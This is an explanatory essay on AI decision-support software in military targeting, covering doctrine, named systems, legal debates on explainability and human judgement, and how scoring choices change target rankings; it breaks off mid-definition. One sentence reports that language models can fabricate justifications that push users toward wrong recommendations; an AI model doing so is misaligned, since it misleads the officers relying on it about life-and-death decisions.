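# Decision-support systems for military targeting: explanation and human judgement under time pressure

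## How military targets are chosen and where ranking software comes in

The U.S. Air Force instruction *AFI14-417* (2026) defines military targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to each, based on the commander's goals. A target can be a building, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something intangible, such as an online account.

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends or ranks options, leaving the formal decision to a person. In targeting, it finds possible targets, proposes them for attack and ranks them. The armed forces of the United States, Israel and Ukraine use software of this general kind. Officers often approve its recommendations quickly and without seeing how the software reached them. Much of the dispute about these systems is over whether such approval still counts as human judgement.

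### Planned targets

The US military's joint manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), describes a six-phase targeting cycle, and NATO's *AJP-3.9* (November 2021) uses nearly the same phases. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of the US manual that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026). The Pentagon has not released the new version (SoftwareSeni's vendor blog post, *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*), so outsiders still work from the 2018 edition.

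Suppose the joint force commander, who directs the land, sea and air forces in an operation, wants to keep the enemy's aircraft on the ground. In phase one the commander states that aim, sets priorities and says who may approve what. In NATO, member governments also approve broad sets of targets in advance.

In phase two, target development, analysts study the enemy air force as a system of runways, radars, munitions and fuel, and ask which parts matter most and which are easiest to damage. *JP 3-60* divides importance into four factors, including how soon a loss affects the enemy and how long it takes to repair, and vulnerability into six, including reserves and mobility. A fuel depot may be vital to the air force, but if the airfields have full tanks, losing it will not affect operations for weeks. Any ranking, by a person or by software, has to weigh these factors against each other even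 though they have no common scale.

An analyst who thinks the depot is worth attacking proposes it, a step called target nomination, and opens an electronic folder on it. Once the folder meets a set standard, the depot joins a list of candidates. The commander may ask intelligence agencies to vet it, a step the manual reserves for targets with a high risk of mistaken identity or with possible civilian use. A validation board then checks the depot against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. In NATO, the commander chairs this board or delegates the chair, and legal staff support it. NATO validation also includes checking whether the sources behind the target are accurate and credible. Hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites belong on a separate no-strike list.

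Validation only makes a target eligible for attack. The land, sea and air commands nominate the targets they want struck in the coming period, and staff merge these nominations into one draft list in order of priority. They then draw a cut line where they expect aircraft and munitions to run out. The order matters because targets above the line will probably be attacked and those below it probably will not, although neither outcome is guaranteed.

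In phase three, specialists match the depot with a weapon, and trained staff estimate the likely harm to civilians. The manual rules out settling the matter "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", and cases above a set threshold of expected harm go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. In phase four, the commander approves, rejects or amends the list, and the staff assign forces. In phase five, the unit that will carry out the attack plans it and checks again that the depot still matters and is at the location recorded in the folder. Phase six is an assessment of the damage and of whether to attack again.

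### Targets that appear suddenly

A missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel cannot wait for the next list. For such cases the doctrine has dynamic targeting, which usually runs within the current 24 hours. Whether the target moves is not the test: the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in its 2021 edition, applies the term to anything that staff identify too late to include in the plan. (The service reissued this manual on 1 May 2026 with 50 revised definitions, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026).)

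Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A sensor detects the launcher. Analysts confirm what it is and fix its position, and sensors then follow it. In the "target" step, officers validate the target, check for restrictions, choose a weapon, estimate civilian harm and decide whether to strike. For the fuel depot, this work may have taken several boards and several days. An order then goes to a crew, and after the strike someone makes a first estimate of the result.

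Whoever holds what NATO calls target engagement authority decides whether to strike, and a commander may delegate that authority. For the most urgent targets, *JP 3-60* recommends giving it to the command post with the best knowledge of events and direct communication with the crews. It asks for the same diligence as with planned targets but acknowledges that staff may know fewer details about an urgent target when they strike it. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete nearly the whole targeting sequence alone, with much less coordination and approval.

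### Where software enters

Decision-support software dates from the 1970s, when it ran on hand-built decision trees. Current systems learn patterns from data. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) find uses for them in most of the targeting cycle. The exception is setting aims, where they judge AI support to be more an aspiration than a reality.

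Detection comes first. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes image-recognition models that pick out vehicles, aircraft and weapons in sensor footage, and other models that sift radar returns, telephone calls and social-media posts. Other software merges these streams. MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite, radar, acoustic and ship-tracking data. Palantir says the product also notifies users when the data meet conditions they have set.

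Software can nominate targets by flagging people when data on their daily habits correlate with data on people already under suspicion. Ranking software puts candidates in order. Blanchard and Bruun cite an American start-up that has advertised a chatbot to help choose a munition for a target. Software that maps critical infrastructure could improve estimates of civilian harm, and software can also help assess the damage after a strike.

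Four systems come up again and again in public debate:

- Maven Smart System is a US platform with a digital map display that every American combatant command uses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).
- Gospel is an Israeli system that reportedly recommends buildings and other structures for attack.
- Lavender is an Israeli system that reportedly marks individual people as suspected members of armed groups.
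- Delta is a Ukrainian system that gathers reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on a shared map.

Ranking targets that people have already listed differs from proposing new ones. Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* relays an unnamed US official's account of ranking, in which people give a language model a list of potential targets, ask it to set priorities based on factors such as aircraft positions, and review the answer. A model used this way might rank a radar site above a fuel depot, but it should not add a house that no analyst had considered, which is what a system that nominates targets does.

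A bad ordering therefore wastes a mission or lifts a weak candidate above the cut line, whereas a bad nomination can make a target of someone who should never have been on any list. The officer reviewing a nomination has to ask who the person is as well as how urgent the strike is. Ranking can still do harm if the list people supply is out of date, because it will repeat the old error with a new score. Blanchard and Bruun add that software that prioritises targets influences which ones its user looks at in the first place.

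### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The official definition quoted in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* includes weapons that an operator can override. If the human does nothing, an autonomous weapon will still attack, while a decision-support system will only display its recommendation.

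Supporters of targeting software emphasise this difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support tools. One of them says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that choosing a target is "fundamentally a decision that a human should make". Blanchard and Bruun write that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. They conclude that safety depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard that output.

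Some equipment can operate either as decision support or as an autonomous weapon. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it fires on its own. Very fast approval can have much the same effect as auto-fire. Suppose an officer has ten seconds for each recommendation, sees nothing on the screen but the recommendation itself, and approves nearly all of them. This is formally decision support, because no attack happens without the officer's click, but in practice the officer adds little that auto-fire would lack and has become what Blanchard and Bruun call a "passive approver". Some American lawmakers want the rules to cover more than weapons. A House committee's defence bill for 2027 would direct the Pentagon to extend its directive on autonomous weapons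 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

### Opacity, explanation and misplaced trust

A system is opaque when its user cannot tell how it reached its output. The sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three causes of opacity in 2016. The first is secrecy, as when an officer sees that a house ranks fourth but lacks permission to know which intercepted calls put it there. The second is lack of technical training. A screen may show a confidence score of 0.8 when nobody in the room knows whether eight in ten such targets turn out to be real. The third is a mismatch between the model and human reasoning. The ranking comes from thousands of small numerical weights, which even the engineers who built the model cannot restate as reasons. A security clearance can remove the secrecy and a course can supply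 the training, but neither helps with the mismatch. In military systems these causes combine. Ashley Deeks, a legal scholar whose book is cited in DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), calls the combination of government secrecy and AI opacity a "double black box".

Explainability is how well users can understand and check the reasons for a system's output. A system that gives radar emissions that began on Tuesday as the reason for a high rank, and links to the recording, is more explainable than one that shows only a score. But a clear explanation can still be false. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned in April 2025 that large language models can fabricate justifications and make users more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

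Users can rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, which is called automation bias, or less, which is called algorithm aversion. For example, an officer shows automation bias by approving a strike because the score is high, despite noticing children's bicycles outside the supposed barracks. An officer who has had one false alarm shows algorithm aversion by ignoring a correct warning that families are sheltering in the building. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following the advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong.

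### Two sources of time pressure

The U.S. Air Force describes time-sensitive targets as needing an immediate response because they are fleeting and either highly valuable or dangerous to friendly forces. A launcher, for example, can fire or return to its tunnel within minutes. *JP 3-60* advises commanders to settle as much as possible beforehand, including who may decide and how much risk is acceptable. It allows that in a major campaign a commander may accept more risk to civilians to hit weapons of mass destruction quickly.

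In other cases a force creates its own time pressure by producing more targets than its staff can examine without rushing. Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, whose account GZERO Media (2026) summarises. Processing a target does not mean striking it, but 5,000 a day is one every 17 seconds around the clock. Many people share the work, yet a hundred reviewers, each working an eight-hour shift and doing nothing else, would have less than ten minutes per target. Manson concludes that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Critics gave a similar warning at a Washington hearing in September 2026, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Developers are aiming for more speed, and *Agentic-AI tool aims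 to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) covers one such product.

The difference matters because the remedies differ. A commander who hesitates over the launcher may lose it, but one with a queue of several thousand buildings can strike fewer of them or assign more reviewers, and most of the buildings will still be there tomorrow. There is still a case for striking many targets quickly, because in a large war a slow attacker gives the enemy time to disperse and repair. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, urges armed forces to delegate authority so that they can target quickly and at scale, while keeping legal safeguards. These arguments concern the campaign as a whole. They don't show that any particular building must be approved immediately, and the Air Force manual says that no potential target matters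 "merely because it exists".

In a working headquarters, the same reviewers also have to deal with both pressures, so the time they spend clearing a queue that the force itself created leaves them less time for the launcher.

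## The argument that a commander must understand a recommendation before acting on it

An officer who approves a strike on a house because software ranks it fourth has made a legal decision as well as a military one. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much the officer must know about the ranking before approving the strike. They argue from treaty texts, hypothetical cases and reported practice. Several of their arguments depend on how officers behave, but none of these sources measures that.

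### What the law asks a commander to know

Three rules of the law of war apply. Distinction limits attacks to fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (treaty wording quoted in Dorsey 2025, *Proportionality under Pressure*). The rule on precautions, in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions), requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one. The United States and Israel have not joined this treaty, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the verification rule likely to be customary law too, which generally binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

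Distinction is easy when a soldier wears a uniform, but when a man wears ordinary clothes, the officer must know what he does and for whom. If doubt remains, the treaty presumes that he is a civilian. Proportionality requires the officer to estimate who else is in the building at that hour and what the strike would gain today. That gain changes during the campaign. A fuel depot, for example, may be worthless once the airfield it serves has fallen. Precautions require the officer to know how old and how good the information is, and whether there is still a way to check it. According to *The Erosion of Humane Judgement in Targeting*, commanders must exhaust these precautions before and while they weigh harm against advantage.

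How much checking is enough depends on what "feasible" means. Wolf reports that lawyers usually take it to mean "practicable or practically possible", taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. A force may therefore consider the risk that a target will escape during a longer check. (The ban on deliberately attacking civilians allows no such weighing, whatever the military disadvantage.) Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checking cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. Wolf's reading is less absolute, since striking fewer buildings is also a military disadvantage, but the force must still weigh that against the civilians a slower check would save. Waiting usually makes little military difference when the target is a building, but it can remove the whole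 value of an attack on a mobile launcher.

Lawyers judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes this as a relatively subjective standard that leaves commanders a wide margin. A commander can therefore be wrong without breaking the law, and one who guesses correctly may still have acted unreasonably. Article 57 does not mention software or explanations, so any argument that the law requires an explainable system has to rest on the general rules.

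### Sullivan's argument

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, attempts this in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). His argument has three premises:

1. The law requires a commander to reach a reasonable and honest judgement about an attack.
2. A commander who acts on a recommendation can reach such a judgement only by knowing its basis, meaning the information behind it and how the system weighed that information.
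3. Opaque models hide that basis, even from the people who design them.

Commanders therefore cannot assess the output of such models by legal standards. Sullivan concludes that armed forces should make explainability a priority again, but he does not call for a ban.

He supports the first premise by pointing to the role of explanations in law. Police officers must give reasons for an arrest and judges for a ruling, and in war the legality of an attack often depends on the explanation a state offers for it. He also cites the US Navy's legal handbook, which states that international law does not define direct participation in hostilities and which calls for "an honest determination" from the available facts. Canada expects commanders to have an honest and reasonable expectation of what an attack will contribute, and Germany has said that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are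 possible.

The second premise comes from applying each rule in turn. A commander who does not know what information made someone a target will have difficulty verifying that target. The duty of constant care, also in Article 57, requires awareness of a changing situation, and an unexplained recommendation may reflect conditions that no longer hold. The third premise rests mainly on the mismatch between large models and human reasoning, which remains even for someone with a security clearance.

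The argument is more persuasive for proportionality than for distinction. Sullivan himself expects software to recognise many targets more accurately than people do, and an officer can compare a supposed tank with a photograph, but no photograph can show whether civilian deaths would be excessive. If software combines expected deaths and expected advantage into a single rank, an officer who accepts that rank accepts a trade-off between lives and military gains without seeing it. The Asser Institute's *The Influence of AI Decision Support Systems on Legal Assessments* (2023) summarises the work of the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock, who concludes that these systems cannot make the value judgements that proportionality needs. Dorsey points out that armed forces were turning this judgement into arithmetic before they had AI, for instance with preset cut-off values for civilian deaths, and fears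 that fast software will entrench the habit.

### Control over the whole targeting cycle

Sullivan considers one commander facing one recommendation. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine the steps before that point. They dispute the common view that decision-support systems are harmless because a person makes the final decision. Drawing on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023, they argue that such systems are now used in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and may displace people from legally significant decisions before the final one. When software takes over the work of analysts and the validation board, the commander may receive only a conclusion, without anyone on the staff having examined the evidence for it.

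The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, says in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision Making* (2024) that a commander may use software to help identify people or estimate civilian harm, but must not let its output replace human judgement on whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* adds that users must be able to understand and challenge an output, check it against another source, and have time to deliberate. Relying on a single output to decide that an object is a lawful target "is unlikely to satisfy this obligation". Even a perfect explanation would not meet these conditions if the officer had only seconds to read it.

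Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, turn similar concerns into a general standard. The British campaign group Article 36 had distinguished meaningful from perfunctory human control of autonomous weapons. Amoroso and colleagues extend the idea to decision support. Under their standard, the people who decide must be in a position to:

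- assess whether what the system claims to have detected is true;
- form a considered and well-informed judgement of its recommendation;
- evaluate the likely effects of acting on it;
- filter its information and advice.

They reason that the person serves as a fail-safe. Research on deliberately misleading inputs has shown that AI systems make perceptual mistakes a human would easily avoid, so a person with the means and time to check can catch them. Without those, they write, the result is a "procedural façade of control".

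They also question whether fast software saves time at all. A nuclear missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, and supporters of AI in early warning hope that quicker detection will give leaders longer to think. But even a very accurate detector can occasionally raise a false alarm, and with nuclear weapons a single one could be catastrophic. Someone therefore has to check each alarm, which may use up the minutes the software saved. Similarly, in a conventional strike, software that cuts a target search from hours to minutes saves all that time only if nobody has to repeat any of the search to confirm the result.

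Part of this argument rests on a psychological claim by Amoroso and colleagues, who expect hurried officers to defer to the machine. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that legal scholars often assume such deference without evidence and ignore algorithm aversion, and his own experiment found no automation bias. The standard applies whichever error is more common, because an officer who rejects a correct warning has also failed as a fail-safe and needs the same information to do better. The standard's legal status is less secure. Amoroso and colleagues hold that existing law can be read as requiring this kind of control, but they also want states to write it into a treaty or, failing that, into military manuals.

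### Informants, analysts and test results

Commanders have always acted on information whose basis they could not fully inspect. For example, an informant may say that a house is a weapons store, or an analyst may recognise a voice on a telephone line without being able to say exactly how. If a reasonable commander may rely on them, the second premise seems to set a stricter standard for software than the law has ever set for people. Wolf quotes a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war-crimes tribunal in The Hague. The committee said that a commander must set up "an effective intelligence gathering system" and have forces use available technical means to identify targets. A commander can fulfil this duty to run a sound process without reconstructing how each analyst thinks.

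The comparison with people also supports Sullivan's argument, because a commander can ask an analyst where the informant was standing, who else saw the weapons and whether the source has been wrong before. A confidence score of 0.8 provides none of this information. Errors can also spread further with software, because a flaw in a model can recur in every case it handles, while a careless analyst affects only their own cases. Software deserves the same trust as a good analyst only if it comes with comparable information, such as links to the original recordings, the age of each item and a record of past mistakes.

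All of those are provenance, and none reveals the model's internal workings. Sullivan's word "basis" covers both, and much of the dispute is about which one the law requires. Suppose software picks out a warehouse from drone footage, and an officer who watches the footage sees men loading rockets. The officer has verified the target and needn't know which pixels triggered the software's selection. Now suppose the software marks a man because of a pattern across thousands of telephone records. No single record incriminates him, and the case against him rests entirely on how the model weighs them together. Here the officer must either understand the weighing or find independent evidence. Sullivan's second premise is therefore too broad as a general rule, but it holds in exactly the cases where the software finds something no person could have seen.

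A defender of opaque systems could answer that testing makes understanding unnecessary, just as people trust a thermometer without knowing how it works. Wolf gives test results a place in the law by dividing targeting into stages. A state first decides which class of people it may attack, for instance active members of an armed group. It then chooses a method for sorting people into that class and the features to sort by, and only then classifies and locates a particular person. The duty to verify applies at every stage, so choosing a method that wrongly marks fewer civilians can itself be a required precaution, even before anyone considers a particular target. Much of the judgement in Sullivan's first premise may thus take place months before a strike, but some is still needed later. In Wolf's example, lawyers carefully classify a factory as military, but pilots bomb a similar one because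 their orders keep them too high to tell the two apart.

Test results can also mislead when fighters make up a smaller share of the population than they did in the test. For example, a city might have 100,000 adults, 2,000 of them fighters, and a system might correctly mark 95 per cent of fighters and wrongly mark 5 per cent of civilians. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of each, 95 of every 100 people it marked would be fighters. In the city it would mark 1,900 fighters and 4,900 civilians, so nearly three-quarters of the people on the list would be civilians. The system's error rates are the same in both cases, and no explanation of an individual entry would reveal that the share of fighters had changed. A stricter threshold would mark fewer civilians but miss more fighters.

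Even an accurate error rate doesn't show whether a particular recommendation is correct. Amoroso and colleagues stress how hard it is to infer a system's behaviour on a given input from its overall accuracy. If one name in ten is wrong, the officer knows that a list of 200 contains about 20 mistakes but not which ones, while Article 57 concerns the particular people or objects under attack. The enemy can also change the error rate. The ICRC warns that forces that deliberately act unpredictably can quickly make training data obsolete. A good test record can justify a lighter check on each name, but the officer still has to make that check.

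### Familiarity and practical judgement

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) argues that the debate overrates explanation, which mainly helps the engineers who build and repair a system. A short explanation leaves out the subtle factors that cause errors, and a long one requires more time and technical knowledge than soldiers in combat have. Wood thinks soldiers need to be able to predict when the system will go wrong, which they learn by training with that particular system.

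Wood's model is the handler of a combat dog, who cannot read the dog's mind but knows when it will misbehave. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy. A stranger with a written description of them would still struggle, because "faster than usual" doesn't help someone who doesn't know how the dog usually sniffs. Wood also fears that officials will treat explainability as a box to tick and stop insisting on skilled handlers. He cites the American cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew misidentified an Iranian airliner as a fighter jet and killed the 290 people aboard. He blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units, not opacity.

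Wood's claims are narrower than a general case against explanation. He states that he isn't opposed to explainable AI, writes largely about weapons, and assumes that developers act in good faith and set systems to err towards missing fighters rather than marking civilians. The dog analogy also fits target nomination badly. A handler watches the same scene as the dog and soon learns whether it was right, but an officer who approves a name from a list may never find out whether the dead man was a fighter. Without that feedback, familiarity with the system can lead to unfounded confidence. Knowing how a system usually behaves helps the officer decide which names to check first, but it isn't evidence about whether a particular man is a fighter.

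Wood and Rebera (2026) take the idea further in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, arguing that trained intuition and good character can offset some of the problems of opacity. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. A commander under attack from several directions may keep better control by letting software intercept incoming missiles than by making every decision while exhausted.

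They argue that, other things being equal, a commander should not deploy an opaque system. She should turn to one only when she would otherwise have no capacity left to judge critical decisions, and only after looking for transparent software or subordinates who could take on the work. No one should deploy a system without a minimal understanding of how it works and what mistakes it might make. Nothing in their argument supports approving a recommendation without checking it. In one of their examples, a system flags an unarmed man as a threat, and no harm follows because a person looks at the video and sees no weapon.

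Wood and Rebera's account has a practical weakness. They imagine a "judgment meter" running from 100 to 0, and say that a commander who has delegated tasks should finish the day close to zero, because a higher reading would mean she had delegated too much. That leaves her almost no reserve for a surprise attack in the evening. It also means that she hands work to an opaque system when she has the least judgement left to review its output. As they point out, superiors can take the decision away from a tired subordinate, but the superiors may be tired too. Wood and Rebera present their proposal as one layer of safety alongside technical and institutional measures, and say that explainability can help commanders decide what limits to set.

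### The Israeli legal defence

Israel's defenders answer Sullivan by pointing to the human review that follows the software's suggestion. Wolf reports Israel's position that critics should consider the whole targeting process, in which its forces verify targets just as they would without AI. According to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE (2026), lawyers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise suggested targets in a "Target Room", and only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. If so, the software only supplies leads for people to assess, so the commander needs to know the evidence that the Target Room has assembled, and the model's internal workings matter much less.

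The article accepts that commanders who don't understand a system may struggle to evaluate how it identifies risks, that this matters for the duty to verify, and that unexplained outputs could hinder later investigations of possible violations. As a remedy it proposes "functional understanding", meaning that commanders should know which data feed a system, how the system weights them and where it is vulnerable, and should practise spotting anomalies in simulations. This resembles the knowledge that Wood wants handlers to have, and a course could teach much of it. But nobody can restate a large model's weighting in human terms. And a commander who knows that a system generally gives weight to telephone contacts still doesn't know whether those contacts are the reason it listed a particular man.

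The defence therefore depends on how long the human review takes and whether it draws on evidence that the software did not select. Press reports and the Israeli army disagree about both. JUSTICE argues that, until data show otherwise, nobody can dismiss the possibility that AI will help commanders comply with the law. That is fair, but the same lack of data leaves the opposite possibility open. Article 57 puts the duty to verify on the attacker, so doubt about a tool is a reason to check its output more carefully. Human Rights Watch goes too far in the other direction when it says that fielding a system without sufficient understanding of its behaviour "precludes compliance", because a force could use a poorly understood system only for leads and confirm each one by other means.

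### Lawful targets in large numbers

A separate objection would stand even if every recommendation were accurate and fully explained. The law of war forbids some attacks and permits others, but it generally does not require any. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Autonomous Weapons and the Significance of Choosing Not to Use Force* lists reasons why soldiers spare people they could lawfully kill, including compassion and the hope of reconciliation after the war, and adds that they may have no apparent reason. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, oppose autonomous weapons even if these weapons follow the rules better than humans do.

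Shereshevsky applies related reasoning, developed with Yuval Shany, to decision support. Armed forces have also used less force than the law permits because they could not find or strike every lawful target. In his illustration, people might identify a hundred targets in a year, while an AI system might identify fifty in a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Such a system weakens that practical limit on force. The proportionality rule doesn't replace the limit, because it applies to each attack separately. If a force carries out 5,000 strikes, and each is expected to kill two civilians and gain a military advantage that justifies those deaths, 10,000 civilians may die without any attack being unlawful, even if every strike is explained to the commander.

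Shereshevsky discusses tightening the proportionality rule for strikes that rely on these systems. The law could presume such a strike illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed level, or allow civilian harm only when the target has high value. He sees problems with both. States would have to agree on what counts as high value, and a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

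Shereshevsky presents the argument as theory and says that no empirical findings support it. The software could also reduce harm to civilians, since a force with more targets to choose from could pick those that endanger fewer of them. Whether a force does so depends on its aims, and Shereshevsky expects the danger to be greatest where hatred between the two sides has already weakened moral restraint. He leaves open whether armies in such wars would destroy much less without the software, or would attack as many targets as their human analysts could find.

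## Why two systems given the same data can rank targets differently

Two systems given the same intelligence can rank different targets first without either being faulty. A ranking depends partly on choices that intelligence cannot settle, such as how much weight to give urgency relative to military value, and partly on chance differences in training. An invented example with three targets shows most of the causes.

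### Weights and the rule that combines them

Suppose P is a headquarters in a busy district, Q is a moving missile launcher and R is a fuel depot outside town. Each target has a score from 0 to 1 on each of four criteria. A higher score always favours an attack, so 0.95 for low civilian risk means few civilians are likely to be nearby.

| Target | Military value | Urgency | Certainty of identification | Low civilian risk |
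|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (headquarters) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Q (launcher) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| R (depot) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The simplest way to turn four scores into one is a weighted sum. The system multiplies each score by a weight for that criterion's importance and adds the results. With weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, P gets 0.54 + 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.05, or 0.71, and comes first. A second set of weights puts Q first, and a third puts R first.

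| Weights, in the order of the columns above | P | Q | R | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.57 | P |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.585 | Q |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.805 | R |

The second set of weights might suit a force under missile fire, and the third a force with strict orders to spare civilians. More intelligence would not show which set is right. P scores 0.3 higher than Q on value, its only advantage, and 0.6 lower on urgency, so a system that uses a weighted sum and ranks P above Q must weight value more than twice as heavily as urgency. An officer who disagrees with that priority has a reason to reject the ranking without knowing anything else about the software.

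Changing the arithmetic can also change the ranking, even with the first set of weights. A weighted product, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, puts Q narrowly ahead of P, by 0.661 to 0.654. It penalises very low scores, such as P's 0.3 for urgency, more than a weighted sum does, because a sum lets high scores make up for low ones. The two rules differ most when scores are extreme. A building with perfect scores for value, urgency and civilian risk but a zero for identification, because nobody knows what it is, scores 0.9 under the weighted sum, well above P, Q and R, but zero under the weighted product.

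A system can also set a minimum score for identification. If the minimum is 0.65, P is removed and Q ranks first. If it is 0.8, only R remains. The legal presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt works like such a minimum. Unless an earlier check has removed the doubtful candidates, a system that combines identification with other factors into one total lets high scores on those factors offset doubt about identification, which the law does not allow.

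Some scoring methods rescale each criterion so that the best candidate on the list gets 1 and the worst gets 0. With the first set of weights, P then leads Q by 0.600 to 0.401. Suppose someone adds a target, S, which scores 0.1 on military value and the same as P on everything else. S comes last, but it lowers the bottom of the scale for military value. This raises Q's rescaled score on that criterion, and Q overtakes P by 0.626 to 0.600, even though the data on P and Q haven't changed.

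### Old records, training labels and alert thresholds

R leads under the third set of weights mainly because of its 0.95 for low civilian risk. Suppose that score comes from a two-year-old survey that found no homes near the depot. A system that doesn't account for the survey's age gives R 0.805 and ranks it first. A system that discards old records can leave the criterion out for R and scale up the other weights, which gives R 0.708 and keeps it first. It can instead fill in a neutral 0.5, which gives R 0.625 and puts it behind Q. Or it can fill in zero, the worst possible score, which gives R 0.425 and puts it last. R stays first only if its score for low civilian risk is above about 0.59, so a new survey could change the order.

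Staff can judge these treatments only if they know the record is old. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, advise commanders to ask how a system's data are generated and collected, how often they are updated, and what irregularities they might contain. They also warn that a model that learned to spot flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

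The scores may come from a model, and a model trained on labelled examples reproduces the labellers' definitions. One team may have labelled every lorry with a raised frame as a launcher, and another only those that soldiers later confirmed on the ground. If the second team's model gives Q 0.3 for identification instead of 0.7, Q falls from second place to last under the third set of weights. Labelling people also involves a legal judgement. "Member of an armed group" can include or exclude the group's clerks and drivers. If two teams label them differently, their models will mark different people, even if each model reproduces its own labels perfectly.

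A model can also learn something the labellers never intended. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer model that relied strongly on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already considered cancerous. A targeting model trained on past nominations could similarly learn where analysts tended to look. It would do well on old cases but add little to what the analysts already knew.

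An alert threshold is the minimum score a target needs to appear on the screen. If the threshold is 0.7 for each of the three weighted sums above, each officer sees only one target, and each sees a different one. At 0.65, Q appears on all three screens.

Two models can also agree at one threshold and disagree at another. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives the example of two models with identical yes-or-no answers, where one puts the risk in a particular case at 9.3 per cent and the other puts it at 40.0 per cent. With a threshold of 50 per cent, neither raises an alert. At 30 per cent, only the second does. In a ranking by risk, the same case could be near the bottom of one list and much higher on the other.

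### Several models that fit the same data

Someone could in principle look up every choice described so far, but training adds differences that nobody chose. Several models can fit the same data about equally well but disagree on individual cases, which is called model multiplicity.

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) described a closely related problem and named it the "Rashomon" effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same events. Suppose an analyst wants the best equation using five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 combinations, and generally many of them fit within 1 per cent of the best. Breiman illustrated this with three such equations. No variable appeared in all three, so an analyst would draw a different conclusion from each about which variables matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting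 points and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data. Removing a random 2 or 3 per cent of the data could give him a very different decision tree with almost the same accuracy. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) returns to the consequence that statisticians cannot determine from the data which of these models generated it.

Breiman was mainly concerned with conflicting explanations. Two models can tell different stories and still give the same answers, which would leave a target list unchanged. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, therefore measured conflicts between the answers. They take the most accurate model of a given type and consider all its competitors, meaning every model of that type whose error rate is higher by no more than a small margin, ε. They then define two quantities:

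- Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one competitor contradicts the best model.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single competitor contradicts it.

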